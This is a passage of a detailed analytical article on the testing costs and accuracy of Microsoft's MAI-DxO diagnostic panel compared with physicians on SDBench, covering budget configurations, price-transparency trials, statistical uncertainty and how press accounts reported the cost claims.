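The instant answer corresponds to guessing disease A in the worked example. It shows how much the base model can infer from two or three sentences, so comparing it with the other configurations shows what the model gains by asking questions and ordering tests.

The "No budget" panel still considers cost, because Dr. Stewardship remains on it and can veto a test. It has no running total or spending limit, so it relies on the model's impression of which tests are expensive.

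The ensemble follows the theory least closely. A test's value depends on what is already known, but the ensemble's panels work on the same case independently, and each has only its own results. One may therefore order an expensive scan when another already has a biopsy result that settles the diagnosis. The extra spending protects against a single panel going wrong early, since the final panel can choose a diagnosis that another panel reached.

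Choosing among the configurations implies a dollar value for a correct diagnosis, though none of them includes one. By Antipov's figures for the *Science* version, removing the budget from the $2,241 configuration adds $3,190 to the average bill and 2.3 percentage points to accuracy, or about $139,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Moving from the $1,303 configuration to the $2,241 one costs about $72,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. A hospital that valued a correct diagnosis at $100,000 should therefore prefer the $2,241 configuration to the other two. These figures are rough, since 2.3 percentage points is only about seven of the 304 cases, but they suggest that running without a budget makes sense only for someone who values a correct diagnosis very highly.

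### Where the system departs from the theory

The largest departure is that the panel, as the preprint describes it, is never told what a correct diagnosis is worth. Dr. Stewardship is instructed to veto expensive, low-yield tests, but the base model has to judge what counts as expensive or low-yield. In the worked example, the same biopsy can be essential or wasteful depending on the value assigned to a correct diagnosis, which MAI-DxO never receives.

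Because the instruction about expensive tests is verbal, the trade-off between cost and information could shift when the base model changes. Microsoft's researchers developed MAI-DxO mainly with GPT-4.1 and later ran it on o3, GPT-5 and others. Two models given the same instruction can differ on which tests are worth their cost, so a hospital that replaced the model would have to measure spending again. If the trade-off were set by an explicit value instead, the hospital could change models and keep the same spending policy.

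Nori and colleagues come closest to stating a rule when they criticize o3 without MAI-DxO for ordering tests that seemed reasonable instead of those that "maximally reduced diagnostic uncertainty per dollar spent". Ranking tests by information per dollar is a sensible way to decide which to order first, but it can't determine when to stop. In the worked example, the blood test raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by 20 percentage points for $50 and the biopsy raises it by 40 points for $2,000, so the blood test is 20 times better per dollar. Once the blood result is in, the biopsy is the only test left, so it ranks first whether the result was positive or negative.

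The probabilities are also uncertain. Dr. Hypothesis is supposed to update them in a Bayesian way, but a language model may write "70 percent" without calculating it. The preprint reports how often MAI-DxO's final diagnoses were right, but not whether diagnoses that the panel considered 80 percent certain were right 80 percent of the time. A stopping rule based on certainty would need probabilities that are accurate in this way.

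There are good reasons to accept all this. The older programs needed a table of probabilities for every disease and finding, and a language model can discuss scurvy or Erdheim-Chester disease without one. A full calculation also grows quickly. With 50 tests available, there are 19,600 ways to pick three for a single round, and the calculation would also have to cover what to do after each possible result. Doctors don't calculate this either, and a precise formula with invented probabilities could easily do worse than a sensible discussion.

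Combining the two seems possible, with the language model estimating the probabilities and ordinary software doing the arithmetic. Someone would still have to choose the value of a correct diagnosis. SDBench counts every correct diagnosis equally, but a single value wouldn't work for real patients, because missing a treatable cancer is much worse than missing a condition that clears up by itself.

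The *Science* version may be more explicit, but published accounts of it differ. 박 reports Microsoft's description that the system precisely quantifies the expected value and cost of tests to find the best diagnostic path. Taken literally, that would be a value-of-information calculation. 字母榜 gives a more detailed description that closely matches the preprint, with the same five roles, three-test limit, veto and optional budget. It says the system assigns numbers to costs and compares the usefulness of tests by discussion. Neither account mentions a formula or a dollar value for a correct diagnosis.

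The more detailed account is probably more reliable, and "quantifies" may refer mainly to the budget tracker. The code that Microsoft has said it will release might not show whether MAI-DxO calculates a test's expected value. 박 mentions only SDBench's evaluation code and the cost-estimation algorithm, and any such calculation would be in MAI-DxO itself.

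## How the physicians ordered tests

Every claim that MAI-DxO saves money is based on a comparison with the physicians' average bill. The physicians followed the same basic rules as MAI-DxO but worked under different conditions. Some of those conditions made their bills look smaller, and others probably made them look larger.

### The 21 physicians in the preprint

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians practicing in the US or the UK, 17 in primary care and four as hospital generalists. Their median experience was 12 years, and the middle half had between 6 and 24 years. About a quarter must have had 24 years or more, which doesn't match Microsoft AI's announcement that each had 5 to 20 years.

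The physicians typed their questions and test orders into a chat window connected to the same Gatekeeper that MAI-DxO used, and they started from the same short summaries. They worked only on the 56 newest cases, in an order randomized for each physician. They had no time limit and could order as many tests as they liked. They never learned whether a diagnosis was right, so they couldn't tell whether they were ordering too few tests or too many.

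The researchers asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. Each completed 36 on average, for a total of 764 diagnoses. The average case took 11.8 minutes and involved 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests, or about one request every 51 seconds, including the time to read the replies. A hospital doctor with a puzzling patient might have days to think while waiting for a biopsy result. The pressure to finish many cases may have led some physicians to settle for a guess, which would have kept their bills low.

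The physicians also had to work from memory. The researchers wanted to measure their "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities" and banned search engines, partly because some now show AI-generated summaries that could have given hints. According to Medical Economics, the restrictions were meant to ensure a direct comparison. But a language model is trained on a great deal of medical writing, while a primary care doctor may not remember which test confirms a disease last encountered in medical school. That doctor could order several plausible tests or give up early, so it is hard to tell whether the ban raised or lowered the average bill.

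### The groups in *Science*

The *Science* version used similar kinds of doctors. Сизов describes them as primary care doctors and general internists who worked individually, and 字母榜 describes them similarly. Neither includes the number of physicians or the countries they practiced in.

The main change was the addition of an open-book group of physicians, who could look things up. According to 字母榜, the $4,725 average bill is for this group, so the usual cost comparison is with open-book physicians. 박 reports that MAI-DxO was about 3.7 times as accurate as the closed-book physicians and 2.3 times as accurate as the open-book ones. It would be a mistake to combine the 3.7 with the $4,725, because they come from different groups.

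Looking things up could lower a physician's testing costs by leading straight to the one test that settles the diagnosis, or raise them by suggesting more diseases to test for. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues saw something like the second effect among language models. The weaker models considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one, which the researchers called a "false economy". If the same is true of physicians, the open-book group may have spent more because it considered more diseases. The closed-book group's costs at the same prices would help to test this, but the accounts of the *Science* paper by 字母榜 and EconoTimes don't include them.

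Internet access also let physicians search for the published case, which the original ban had prevented. A physician who found it could order one confirmatory test and stop, with a correct diagnosis and a very small bill. Only 36 percent of the diagnoses were correct, so this can't have happened often, but even a few such cases would lower the average cost.

Less is known about the physicians who worked on the emergency cases. EconoTimes and 字母榜 each give a single accuracy figure of 47 percent for them, but neither reports whether the physicians could use references or whether any specialized in emergency medicine. Emergency doctors are used to ruling out dangerous conditions quickly, often with scans, so the tests they ordered might have cost a different amount from those ordered by primary care doctors.

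### Whether they saw prices

The physicians in the preprint most likely ordered tests without knowing what each would add to the bill. The preprint doesn't mention showing them prices, giving them a budget or asking them to economize, and it describes the cost as being calculated after a player submits a diagnosis. Medical Economics writes that each decision "incurred a virtual cost", but this could describe the scoring even if the doctors never saw a figure. Press accounts of the *Science* version don't settle the question either.

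MAI-DxO had more help limiting costs than the physicians did. Even its no-budget configuration had Dr. Stewardship to object to expensive tests, and the budgeted ones also had estimated prices, a running total and a spending limit. The physicians' situation was closer to that of a language model running without MAI-DxO. The plain prompt for those models was to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, and it didn't mention cost.

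In the *Science* paper, adding a budget reduced MAI-DxO's average bill by 59 percent, to $2,241. No one knows how much less the physicians would have spent if they had been given the same prices and budget.

The physicians may also not have known that going back to questions after a test adds another $300 visit fee. They asked an average of 6.6 questions a case. If they asked them all at the start, visit fees made up about $300 of the average bill of $2,963 reported in the preprint. If they ordered a test after every question, the fees came to nearly $2,000. The true figure is probably well below $2,000, but a physician who knew the rule could have avoided most of these fees without losing accuracy.

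Doctors in ordinary practice often order tests without seeing a price, so the comparison is a reasonable estimate of how test costs would differ between a budgeted AI system and doctors as they work now. It is much weaker evidence that MAI-DxO is better at keeping test costs down, because the physicians may not have been trying to do so.

### How much prices change what doctors order

Doctors generally have a poor idea of what tests cost. *Physician Awareness of Diagnostic and Nondrug Therapeutic Costs* (Allan and Lexchin, 2008) reviewed studies that asked doctors to estimate prices and found that only about a third of the estimates were within 20 or 25 percent of the true cost. An earlier review, *Physician Awareness of Drug Cost* (Allan, Lexchin and Wiebe, 2007), found that doctors tended to overestimate the price of cheap drugs and underestimate the price of expensive ones. If they make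 the same mistake with tests, asking them to "keep costs down" would have limited effect on its own. They might skip a few blood tests, which hardly affect a simulated bill, and still order the scan that makes up most of it.

Several trials have tested whether showing physicians the prices of tests changes what they order. One of the oldest, Tierney, Miller and McDonald's *The Effect on Test Ordering of Informing Physicians of the Charges for Outpatient Diagnostic Tests* (1990), is the most like MAI-DxO's budget tracker. The trial included 121 physicians who ordered tests by computer at an academic primary care practice. For half of them, the screen showed the charge for each test and the total for that patient that day. Over 26 weeks, these physicians ordered 14 percent fewer tests per visit than the others, and their charges were 13 percent lower. Hospitalizations and emergency visits were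 similar in the two groups, so there was no obvious sign of harm. Most of the saving disappeared after the researchers switched the display off.

Later hospital trials had mixed results. In *Impact of Providing Fee Data on Laboratory Test Ordering*, Feldman and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 61 laboratory tests at Johns Hopkins Hospital to show a price at the time of ordering or not. Orders for the tests with prices fell by about 9 percent per patient-day, while orders for the others rose by about 6 percent. Sedrak and colleagues (2017) ran a larger, similar trial at three Philadelphia hospitals, covering nearly 143,000 admissions in the year before prices appeared and the year after. They reported no significant overall change in *Effect of a Price Transparency Intervention in the Electronic Health Record on Clinician Ordering of Inpatient Laboratory Tests*.

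The null result deserves a lot of weight because the trial was so large, but the design could have hidden some of the effect. The researchers randomized tests rather than doctors, so the same doctor saw prices for some tests and not for others. If seeing some prices made doctors more careful in general, they would have ordered fewer of the tests shown without prices too, and the comparison would not have captured that reduction. Tierney and colleagues avoided most of this problem by randomizing doctors. Their display also included a running total, which is harder to ignore than a small price beside each test.

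Showing prices could therefore plausibly cut charges by anywhere from nothing to about 13 percent. In the *Science* version, a 13 percent cut would lower the physicians' bill from $4,725 to about $4,110. That is still far more than $2,241, so showing prices alone probably wouldn't have changed the result for the budgeted configurations.

The preprint's widely quoted 20 percent saving is more sensitive to the same cut, which would have lowered the physicians' testing costs from $2,963 to about $2,580, compared with $2,396 for the budgeted configuration. The saving would have fallen from about 19 percent to 7 percent.

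These trials are only a rough guide. They mostly involved routine tests for ordinary patients, whereas SDBench's hard cases may require expensive scans and biopsies. The physicians in the trials also had no spending limit. A firm limit would almost certainly cut spending by more than a price display, but it might also reduce accuracy. Giving a group of physicians the same budget tracker that MAI-DxO had would test this directly.

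### One order at a time

The physicians asked one question or ordered one test at a time, while MAI-DxO grouped its requests, which also put MAI-DxO at a disadvantage. The researchers used the slower method for the physicians because it made the chat window easier to use. Clinicians who reviewed the setup thought grouping was more realistic because it spares patients some discomfort, reduces waiting, and suits how laboratories process samples.

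On the 56 newest cases, MAI-DxO's average bill fell from $5,084 with grouped requests to $3,991 with single requests, which allowed each result to make the next test unnecessary. Its accuracy stayed at 83.9 percent. The physicians in the preprint worked on the same cases, so their $2,963 is comparable with both figures. MAI-DxO cost $2,121 more than the physicians with grouped requests and $1,028 more with single requests, so the difference in method accounts for about half of the gap. One cause of the rest may be that the physicians stopped sooner.

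In *Science*, the gap between the physicians and the no-budget configuration is much smaller, so the way tests were ordered could determine which was cheaper. If single requests reduced MAI-DxO's bill of about $5,430 by the same proportion, it would fall to about $4,260, roughly $460 less than the physicians'. If the physicians had instead grouped their orders, as doctors normally do, and this had raised their bill by the same proportion as MAI-DxO's, they would have spent about $6,000, which is still more than the no-budget configuration.

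This is a reason to doubt that ranking, but not a strong enough one to reverse it. The calculation assumes that the physicians in *Science* also made one request at a time, which the press accounts don't mention, and that GPT-5 would respond like o3. It also relies on an average over only 56 cases, which a few expensive scans can shift. Physicians might not respond like MAI-DxO either, since one who would have stopped after seven tests may still do so however the chat window groups them.

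### Generalists working alone

The most common objection to the study is that these physicians would not normally handle such cases alone. 박 reports that the technology site TechCrunch raised this objection to the *Science* version, noting that specialists or teams usually handle diagnoses this difficult. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out in 2025 that the physicians were not allowed to refer a patient to a specialist or consult a colleague.

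SDBench has no action for referring a patient to another doctor. People usually raise this as an objection to the accuracy results, but it also affects cost. A primary care doctor who suspected an unusual cancer would ordinarily send the patient to an oncologist, who would choose and supervise the advanced tests. In the simulation, the primary care doctor had to order those tests without help or commit to a guess. Ordering alone could waste money on the wrong tests, and guessing would end the case cheaply with a wrong answer. The average bill includes both kinds of case, so it is a poor estimate of what a patient's work-up would cost in a real health system.

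Nori and colleagues accept much of this. They write that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these cases, and they use the cancer example themselves. They say they recruited only generalists because the cases cover so many areas of medicine. A heart specialist would have an advantage in some cases and little in most others. They also leave open whether an AI system should be compared with one physician or with a hospital-like team.

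Their other reply is that the comparison is still useful where specialists are scarce, as in remote or poorly funded clinics. A patient who can't get to a specialist would otherwise rely on a generalist working alone. Сизов quotes a related remark to TechCrunch by Dominic King, a Microsoft AI vice president, who said that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and the supply.

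This is a good answer on accuracy but a weaker one on cost. A clinic without specialists may also have no CT scanner and no one who can take a biopsy from beside a kidney. The simulated bill assumes that every test is available at a large health system's prices, so it is of little use for estimating what MAI-DxO would save at such a clinic.

It is unclear whether a team with specialists would have spent more or less than the generalists. Each specialist would charge for a consultation and might order their own tests, but one who recognized the disease could go straight to the test that confirms it. The researchers could estimate roughly what a hospital team spent, without recruiting anyone, by using the same cost estimator to price the tests that each published case says the patient's real doctors ran. However, the write-ups may leave out some routine or repeated tests.

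## What each configuration and the physicians spent

The table below combines Antipov's averages for the hard cases in *Science* with Сизов's rounded cost for GPT-5 alone, meaning the base model with a short, plain prompt and no panel.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average bill | Compared with open-book physicians' bill | Bill per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 83.2% | $5,431 | 115% | $6,530 |
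| MAI-DxO, budgeted | 80.9% | $2,241 | 47% | $2,770 |
| MAI-DxO, tighter budget | 79.6% | $1,303 | 28% | $1,640 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | about $8,400 | 178% | about $10,650 |
| Open-book physicians | 36.1% | $4,725 | 100% | $13,090 |
| Closed-book physicians | 22.3% | not in press accounts | | |

Сизов reports that MAI-DxO cut GPT-5's testing costs by about $3,000, which leaves roughly the $5,431 that Antipov reports for the no-budget configuration.

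The tests ordered by GPT-5 alone cost the most of any in the table, 78 percent more than the physicians' tests. The base model therefore accounts for most of MAI-DxO's accuracy but none of its savings. Adding the panel cut the cost of tests by about a third, and adding a budget cut it much further. The $1,303 configuration was about as accurate as GPT-5 alone, and its tests cost less than a sixth as much.

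### Cost per correct diagnosis

MAI-DxO with no budget cost 15 percent more than the physicians per case but half as much per correct diagnosis. In 100 cases, the physicians would spend $472,500 and get about 36 right, while MAI-DxO would spend $543,100 and get about 83 right. The additional $70,600 buys 47 more correct diagnoses, at about $1,500 each. MAI-DxO is therefore the better choice here for anyone who thinks a correct diagnosis of a difficult illness is worth more than $1,500.

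Cost per correct diagnosis is a poor guide to choosing among configurations, because it nearly always favors spending less. A system that guessed from the opening summary and ordered nothing would cost $0 per correct diagnosis, even if it were right only once in 100 cases. The cost of each additional correct diagnosis is a better guide. It is about $72,000 for moving up to the $2,241 configuration and $139,000 for then removing the budget.

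Both prices per additional correct diagnosis depend on very few cases. The published percentages correspond to 242 correct diagnoses out of 304 for the $1,303 configuration, 246 for the $2,241 one and 253 with no budget. If the cheapest configuration had solved two more cases, the $72,000 would have doubled. If it had solved four more, it would have matched the accuracy of the $2,241 configuration. A two-case change in the gap between the $2,241 and no-budget configurations would lower the $139,000 to about $108,000 or raise it to about $194,000.

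### How much of the difference could be chance

Press accounts of the *Science* paper don't include confidence intervals. A rough estimate based on the 304 cases puts the 95 percent margin of error on each MAI-DxO accuracy figure at about four percentage points in either direction. The gap of more than 40 points between MAI-DxO and the open-book physicians is far too large to be due to chance, but the gaps between MAI-DxO configurations could be.

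Because the configurations worked on the same cases, McNemar's test offers a more sensitive comparison. It considers only the cases that one configuration solved and the other missed. The $2,241 configuration solved four more cases than the $1,303 one. Even if it solved every case that the cheaper one did, plus those four, a split of four to none would occur by chance about one time in eight, well above the usual threshold of one in 20.

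The seven-case gap between the $2,241 configuration and the no-budget one could meet that standard only if the budgeted configuration solved at most one case that the other missed. That seems unlikely, since a language model can take a different path each time it works on a case. It is therefore unclear whether spending an extra $938 a case, or even an extra $3,190, improves accuracy.

The cost differences between configurations are probably more reliable. Nori and colleagues compared o3 alone with o3 running MAI-DxO without a budget in their preprint. MAI-DxO solved about ten more of the 304 cases, which was not statistically significant, but the cost reduction was highly significant. A difference of thousands of dollars in the average bill is easier to detect than a difference of a few correct answers.

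### The accuracy-cost frontier

The accuracy-cost frontier is a way to compare options without putting a dollar value on a correct diagnosis. An option is on the frontier if no other option is both cheaper and more accurate.

All three MAI-DxO configurations in the table are on the frontier, because each increase in spending comes with an increase in accuracy. GPT-5 on its own is off the frontier, since every MAI-DxO configuration was cheaper and more accurate. The open-book physicians are also off it, but only because of the two budgeted configurations. They spent less than MAI-DxO did without a budget, though they were less accurate.

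The preprint included more options:

| 2025 preprint | Correct diagnoses | Average bill | Bill per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO on o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | $5,780 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 | $3,000 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | $9,990 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | $5,570 |
| Closed-book physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 | $14,890 |

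GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without o3's step-by-step reasoning, was more than twice as accurate as the physicians and cost $218 less per case, which was enough to put the physicians off the frontier. It was also more accurate and less expensive than the most accurate individual physician, who solved 41 percent of the cases. More accurate physicians tended to spend more, as did more accurate language models, though the pattern was weaker among the physicians.

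Nori and colleagues conclude that MAI-DxO outperformed both physicians and off-the-shelf models at every level of cost or accuracy. They mean that MAI-DxO can be adjusted to do better than the alternatives at any given level of spending. Even so, only the budgeted setting in the preprint's table cost less than the physicians.

An option can be on the frontier and still be poor value. In the preprint, moving from the budgeted configuration to the no-budget one cost about $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis, while moving from there to the ensemble cost about $68,000. A hospital that used the ensemble for half its cases and the budgeted configuration for the other half would have averaged 82.7 percent accuracy at $4,790, which is slightly more accurate than the no-budget configuration for nearly the same money. The difference is two or three cases and could be chance, but it suggests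 that being on the frontier isn't enough reason to choose the no-budget configuration by default.

### 304 cases against 56

The preprint's main comparison was between MAI-DxO's average cost over all 304 cases and the physicians' average cost over the 56 newest, which covered a much narrower range of illnesses.

MAI-DxO with no budget averaged $5,084 on the physicians' 56 cases, about 7 percent more than its $4,735 average on the full set. On those 56 cases, its average was 72 percent above the physicians'. Using its full-set average instead understates the difference as 60 percent.

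The budgeted configuration's widely quoted 20 percent saving has the same problem. If its costs were also 7 percent higher on the newer cases that the physicians saw, they would have been about $2,570, a saving of 13 percent. The increase may have been smaller, because a spending limit helps keep difficult cases from becoming expensive.

The mismatch probably remains in *Science*, although Antipov gives both accuracy figures for the 304 cases. All four AI results on the hard cases match a whole number of correct answers out of 304, as they should if each system diagnosed each case once, but neither physician result does. For example, 109 correct answers out of 304 would be 35.9 percent and 110 would be 36.2 percent, so the physicians' 36.1 percent must come from some other number of diagnoses. Physicians may have worked on only some of the cases, or several may have worked on each.

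If the physicians again saw only the 56 newest cases, and those cases again cost 7 percent more, MAI-DxO's bills on the same cases would be about $5,830, $2,410 and $1,400, or 123, 51 and 30 percent of the physicians' bill. The ranking would not change, and the budgeted configurations would still cost about half as much as the physicians, or less.

The physicians' average is also less certain because it covers only 56 cases. Suppose bills have a standard deviation of $4,000, which is plausible when one scan can cost more than $2,000. The standard error would then be about $230 for an average over 304 cases and about $535 for an average over 56. The difference between those averages would have a standard error of about $580. The no-budget configuration cost $706 more than the physicians, which could easily be chance. The $2,241 configuration cost $2,484 less than the physicians, a difference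 of more than four standard errors.

It is therefore safest to say that no-budget MAI-DxO and the physicians spent similar amounts. There is only weak evidence that MAI-DxO was really more expensive, and none that it was cheaper.

### Why the physicians' bill rose

The physicians' average spending rose by 59 percent between the preprint and the *Science* paper. Either the new price list or the switch from closed-book to open-book physicians could explain the increase.

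The AI bills are some evidence of how much the new price list raised costs, because it applied to them too. MAI-DxO's no-budget bill rose by only 15 percent between the two versions, and the bill for the base model alone rose by about 7 percent, from $7,850 for o3 to $8,400 for GPT-5. If the new list had made everyone's tests 59 percent more expensive, the tests GPT-5 ordered would have had to cost about 30 percent less than o3's at the same prices, with or without the panel. That is possible, since the models differ, but it would be a large change.

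The simpler explanation is that prices rose moderately and the open-book physicians ordered more. A 15 percent rise in prices alone would have brought the physicians' bill to about $3,400, leaving about $1,300 unexplained. Access to references is the most obvious possible cause of the rest, since the open-book physicians were also much more accurate, and in the preprint the more accurate physicians tended to spend more.

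The rise is still only partly explained. It may also have happened because the physicians in *Science* were different people, or because they could order several tests at once, which raised MAI-DxO's bill by 27 percent in the preprint. Microsoft could separate these causes by publishing the closed-book physicians' bill, or by using the new list to price the orders from 2025.

The budgeted saving grew from 19 percent in the preprint to 53 percent in *Science*, almost entirely because the physicians spent more. Their bill rose by $1,762, while the bill for the budgeted configuration with about 80 percent accuracy fell by only $155. If the new price list was more expensive, MAI-DxO did become more economical, because its bill stayed nearly flat while prices rose. If the open-book physicians ordered more tests, the larger saving reflects a change in the comparison group.

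If the closed-book physicians had spent about $3,400 at the new prices, the $2,241 configuration would have been 34 percent cheaper than they were, and the $1,303 configuration 62 percent cheaper. MAI-DxO with no budget would have cost about 60 percent more than the physicians, the same gap as in the preprint. The cost comparison could therefore look quite different depending on which group of physicians is used, although the budgeted configurations are cheaper than both groups.

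### GPT-5.5 and the emergency cases

The value of the panel depends on the model that runs it. Сизов reports that GPT-5.5 alone was right on 72 percent of the hard cases, and that MAI-DxO raised this by about 15 points, to nearly 87 percent, at a slightly lower cost. With GPT-5, the panel had added only about four points but saved about $3,000 a case.

GPT-5.5 alone surprisingly did worse than GPT-5 alone. A lack of medical knowledge can't be the reason, because GPT-5.5 solved nearly 87 percent of the cases once it had the panel's instructions. Nori and colleagues suggested in the preprint that a model given a plain prompt defaults to behavior learned in general-purpose training. For GPT-5.5, that may include behavior that suits ordinary questions but not a long diagnosis, such as answering too soon. If so, savings measured against a model's plain-prompt result could change with each new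 release.

Weaker models also became much more accurate with MAI-DxO. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 46.4 percent alone to almost 69 percent with it, still about ten points below GPT-5 alone.

On the emergency cases, GPT-5's accuracy and cost were about the same with MAI-DxO as without it, according to Сизов. GPT-5.5 scored about 85 percent either way, at similar cost. These patients' illnesses were more typical, so MAI-DxO may have had fewer mistakes to prevent.

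This weakens the case that MAI-DxO would save money on ordinary patients, but only when it runs without a budget. For the emergency cases, the accounts give neither a result for a budgeted configuration nor an average bill for the physicians. All the reported dollar figures are for the hard cases.

That leaves little public evidence for some of the coverage. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) says in a subheading that MAI-DxO had lower estimated testing costs on both sets of cases. For the hard cases, this is true only when MAI-DxO is run with a budget. For the emergency cases, it may be true, but readers would need the cost of the physicians' tests to confirm it.

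### Microsoft's cost claim

Microsoft announced the *Science* results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), and news outlets describe its cost claim differently. EconoTimes reports that a cost-optimized version of MAI-DxO reached 81 percent accuracy at less than half the estimated cost of "comparison systems". 박 reports that the estimated cost of a diagnosis with MAI-DxO was a half or a third of the cost with existing systems. Neither account mentions physicians in this comparison.

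In *MAI-DxO de Microsoft*, Blanco (2026) cites Microsoft's announcement for the claim about comparable systems. Blanco then writes that MAI-DxO spent a half or a third of what a physician's typical work-up costs, and attributes this to the *Science* paper.

The figures can be used to check which comparison fits:

| Compared with | $2,241 configuration | $1,303 configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Open-book physicians ($4,725) | 47% | 28% |
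| MAI-DxO with no budget ($5,431) | 41% | 24% |
| GPT-5 alone (about $8,400) | 27% | 16% |

"A half or a third" best fits a comparison with the physicians. Compared with GPT-5 alone, Microsoft could have claimed a quarter or a sixth of the cost. "Less than half" is true of the 81 percent configuration in every row, but it would be an oddly modest description of 27 percent. Microsoft may have meant the physicians, and "systems" may be a loose paraphrase. It may also have meant other language models whose tests cost less than GPT-5's, so the figures don't rule out the version that EconoTimes and 박 report.

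Microsoft's claim about cost holds only for MAI-DxO with a budget, whether Microsoft meant a comparison with GPT-5 or with physicians. Without a budget, MAI-DxO's tests cost 65 percent as much as GPT-5's and 115 percent as much as the physicians'. A headline that says "83 percent accurate" and "half the cost" combines the accuracy of one configuration with the cost of another.

The configuration with 83.2 percent accuracy spent more on tests than the physicians did, but the paper's summary makes it easy to assume the opposite. As quoted in Ummid's *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), the summary describes a system that selects "cost-effective tests", gives the 83.2 percent figure, and ends with the promise of "more accurate, lower-cost diagnoses". It includes no dollar amounts and doesn't mention that this configuration spent more.

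The preprint's summary was more careful about matching accuracy with cost. It reported 80 percent accuracy and savings of 20 percent compared with physicians and 70 percent compared with o3 alone, all for the same budgeted configuration. It gave the ensemble's 85.5 percent separately as the result for maximum accuracy. The equivalent statement for *Science* would be that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 81 percent of the hard cases at 47 percent of the open-book physicians' simulated cost.

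## Why the budgeted system spent less

According to 박, Microsoft says MAI-DxO spends less because it avoids unnecessary tests. That doesn't explain how it could do without tests that the physicians ordered. It may have replaced some of them with questions, the spending limit may have forced it to choose among tests, or GPT-5's medical knowledge may have let it manage with less evidence. The simulation may also have lowered its spending, because questions cost almost nothing in SDBench and a language model makes up some of the test results.

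### Asking before testing

MAI-DxO reportedly asked an average of 25.5 questions before ordering its first test, while physicians asked 5.6. If the preprint's limit of five questions a turn still applied, MAI-DxO averaged more than five turns of questions before it spent anything on tests.

The preprint's hand-sanitizer case shows how this can save money. A patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated after drinking hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning as the cause. It ordered expensive tests, including a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

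MAI-DxO also ran on o3 but approached the case differently from the first round. Dr. Hypothesis suggested, based on when the symptoms began, that the patient might have been exposed to something toxic in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test for toxic alcohols then found raised acetone, which the body produces from the isopropyl alcohol in some sanitizers. MAI-DxO got the diagnosis right for $795. At least $300 of that was the visit fee, so the tests cost no more than $495.

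Nori and colleagues chose this case as an example, so its saving of $2,636 is probably not typical. The saving also depended on an honest answer. A real patient might deny drinking sanitizer, and the doctor would then need more tests. Antipov points out more generally that MAI-DxO did not have to deal with incomplete answers from patients.

The example also doesn't show the effect of a budget, because it comes from a comparison of o3 alone with no-budget MAI-DxO. The 25.5 questions may not show it either. It isn't clear which configuration asked them, but it was most likely the no-budget one, since that produced the main accuracy result. If so, MAI-DxO asked more than four times as many questions as the physicians and still spent 15 percent more. Asking questions first could then help explain why the budgeted configurations spent little, but it couldn't be the only reason.

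The evidence that questions replaced tests consists of one case and a difference between two averages. A better experiment would limit MAI-DxO to about six questions before its first test and measure how much more it spent, but the preprint doesn't include one.

### The panel and the spending limit

The evidence about the budget is much better, because the researchers ran the same base model with and without it. The table splits the fall in the average bill into the parts that came with the panel and with the budget.

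| | Preprint, o3 | *Science*, GPT-5 | *Science*, GPT-5, tighter budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | $7,850 | about $8,400 | about $8,400 |
| Saved by adding the panel | $3,115 | about $2,970 | about $2,970 |
| Saved by then adding the budget | $2,339 | $3,190 | $4,128 |
| Final bill | $2,396 | $2,241 | $1,303 |

The panel and the budget each account for roughly half of the total fall in spending. GPT-5 alone spent about $3,700 more than the physicians. Adding the panel reduced the difference to $706, and adding the budget brought spending below the physicians' level.

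This split depends on adding the panel before the budget. Nori and colleagues did not report a run of o3 with a budget and no panel, so a budget alone might have produced some of the saving credited to the panel. If a budget cut GPT-5's spending by 59 percent, as it did the panel's, GPT-5 alone would spend about $3,470, compared with the physicians' $4,725, though its accuracy under such a limit is unknown.

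Besides debating, the panel was limited to three tests a turn, while the plain prompt for the base model alone set no limit. Ordering in smaller batches saves money by itself, as MAI-DxO's single-request runs showed. A single model with the same three-test limit might achieve part of the panel's saving without simulated doctors.

Two papers from outside Microsoft give further reasons to doubt that debate generally saves money. *CDPR* (2026), which trains one small model to choose examinations, reports that deliberation among several language models raises costs because each round goes back over the case and "tends to request additional confirmatory tests". *GraphDx* (2026) runs MAI-DxO on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. MAI-DxO's tests cost $1,497 a case on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, compared with $340 for GraphDx, a competing system that chooses tests by their estimated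 usefulness.

The GraphDx result comes from the developers of a rival system, who may have put more work into their own system than into their version of MAI-DxO. They attribute the high cost to "uncontrolled exploration", which seems to fit MAI-DxO without a budget better than MAI-DxO with one. Their prices and cases also differ from SDBench's, so $1,497 can't be compared with Microsoft's figures.

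These findings can be reconciled with Microsoft's if a panel's effect depends on how much the base model orders without one. On the hard cases, o3 and GPT-5 ordered so much that Dr. Stewardship had many tests to veto. When a model orders sparingly, there is less to cut, and Dr. Challenger's requests for more evidence could raise the cost. The emergency cases in *Science* fit this explanation, since GPT-5's costs there were about the same with and without the panel.

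The budget's effect is easier to believe, partly because it is large and partly because it appears with both o3 and GPT-5. The spending limit probably contributed more to the effect than showing the prices did. In the hospital trials, showing doctors what tests cost reduced charges by at most 13 percent, compared with a 59 percent reduction under MAI-DxO's budget.

The small drop in accuracy is more surprising. This may be partly because SDBench gives full credit for a correct diagnosis even if no test has confirmed it. A panel that is fairly sure of a cancer can name it without a biopsy and score as well as a panel that paid for one. Confirmatory tests are therefore the natural ones to cancel when money runs short, even though an oncologist would insist on them before starting treatment.

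### What the base model knows

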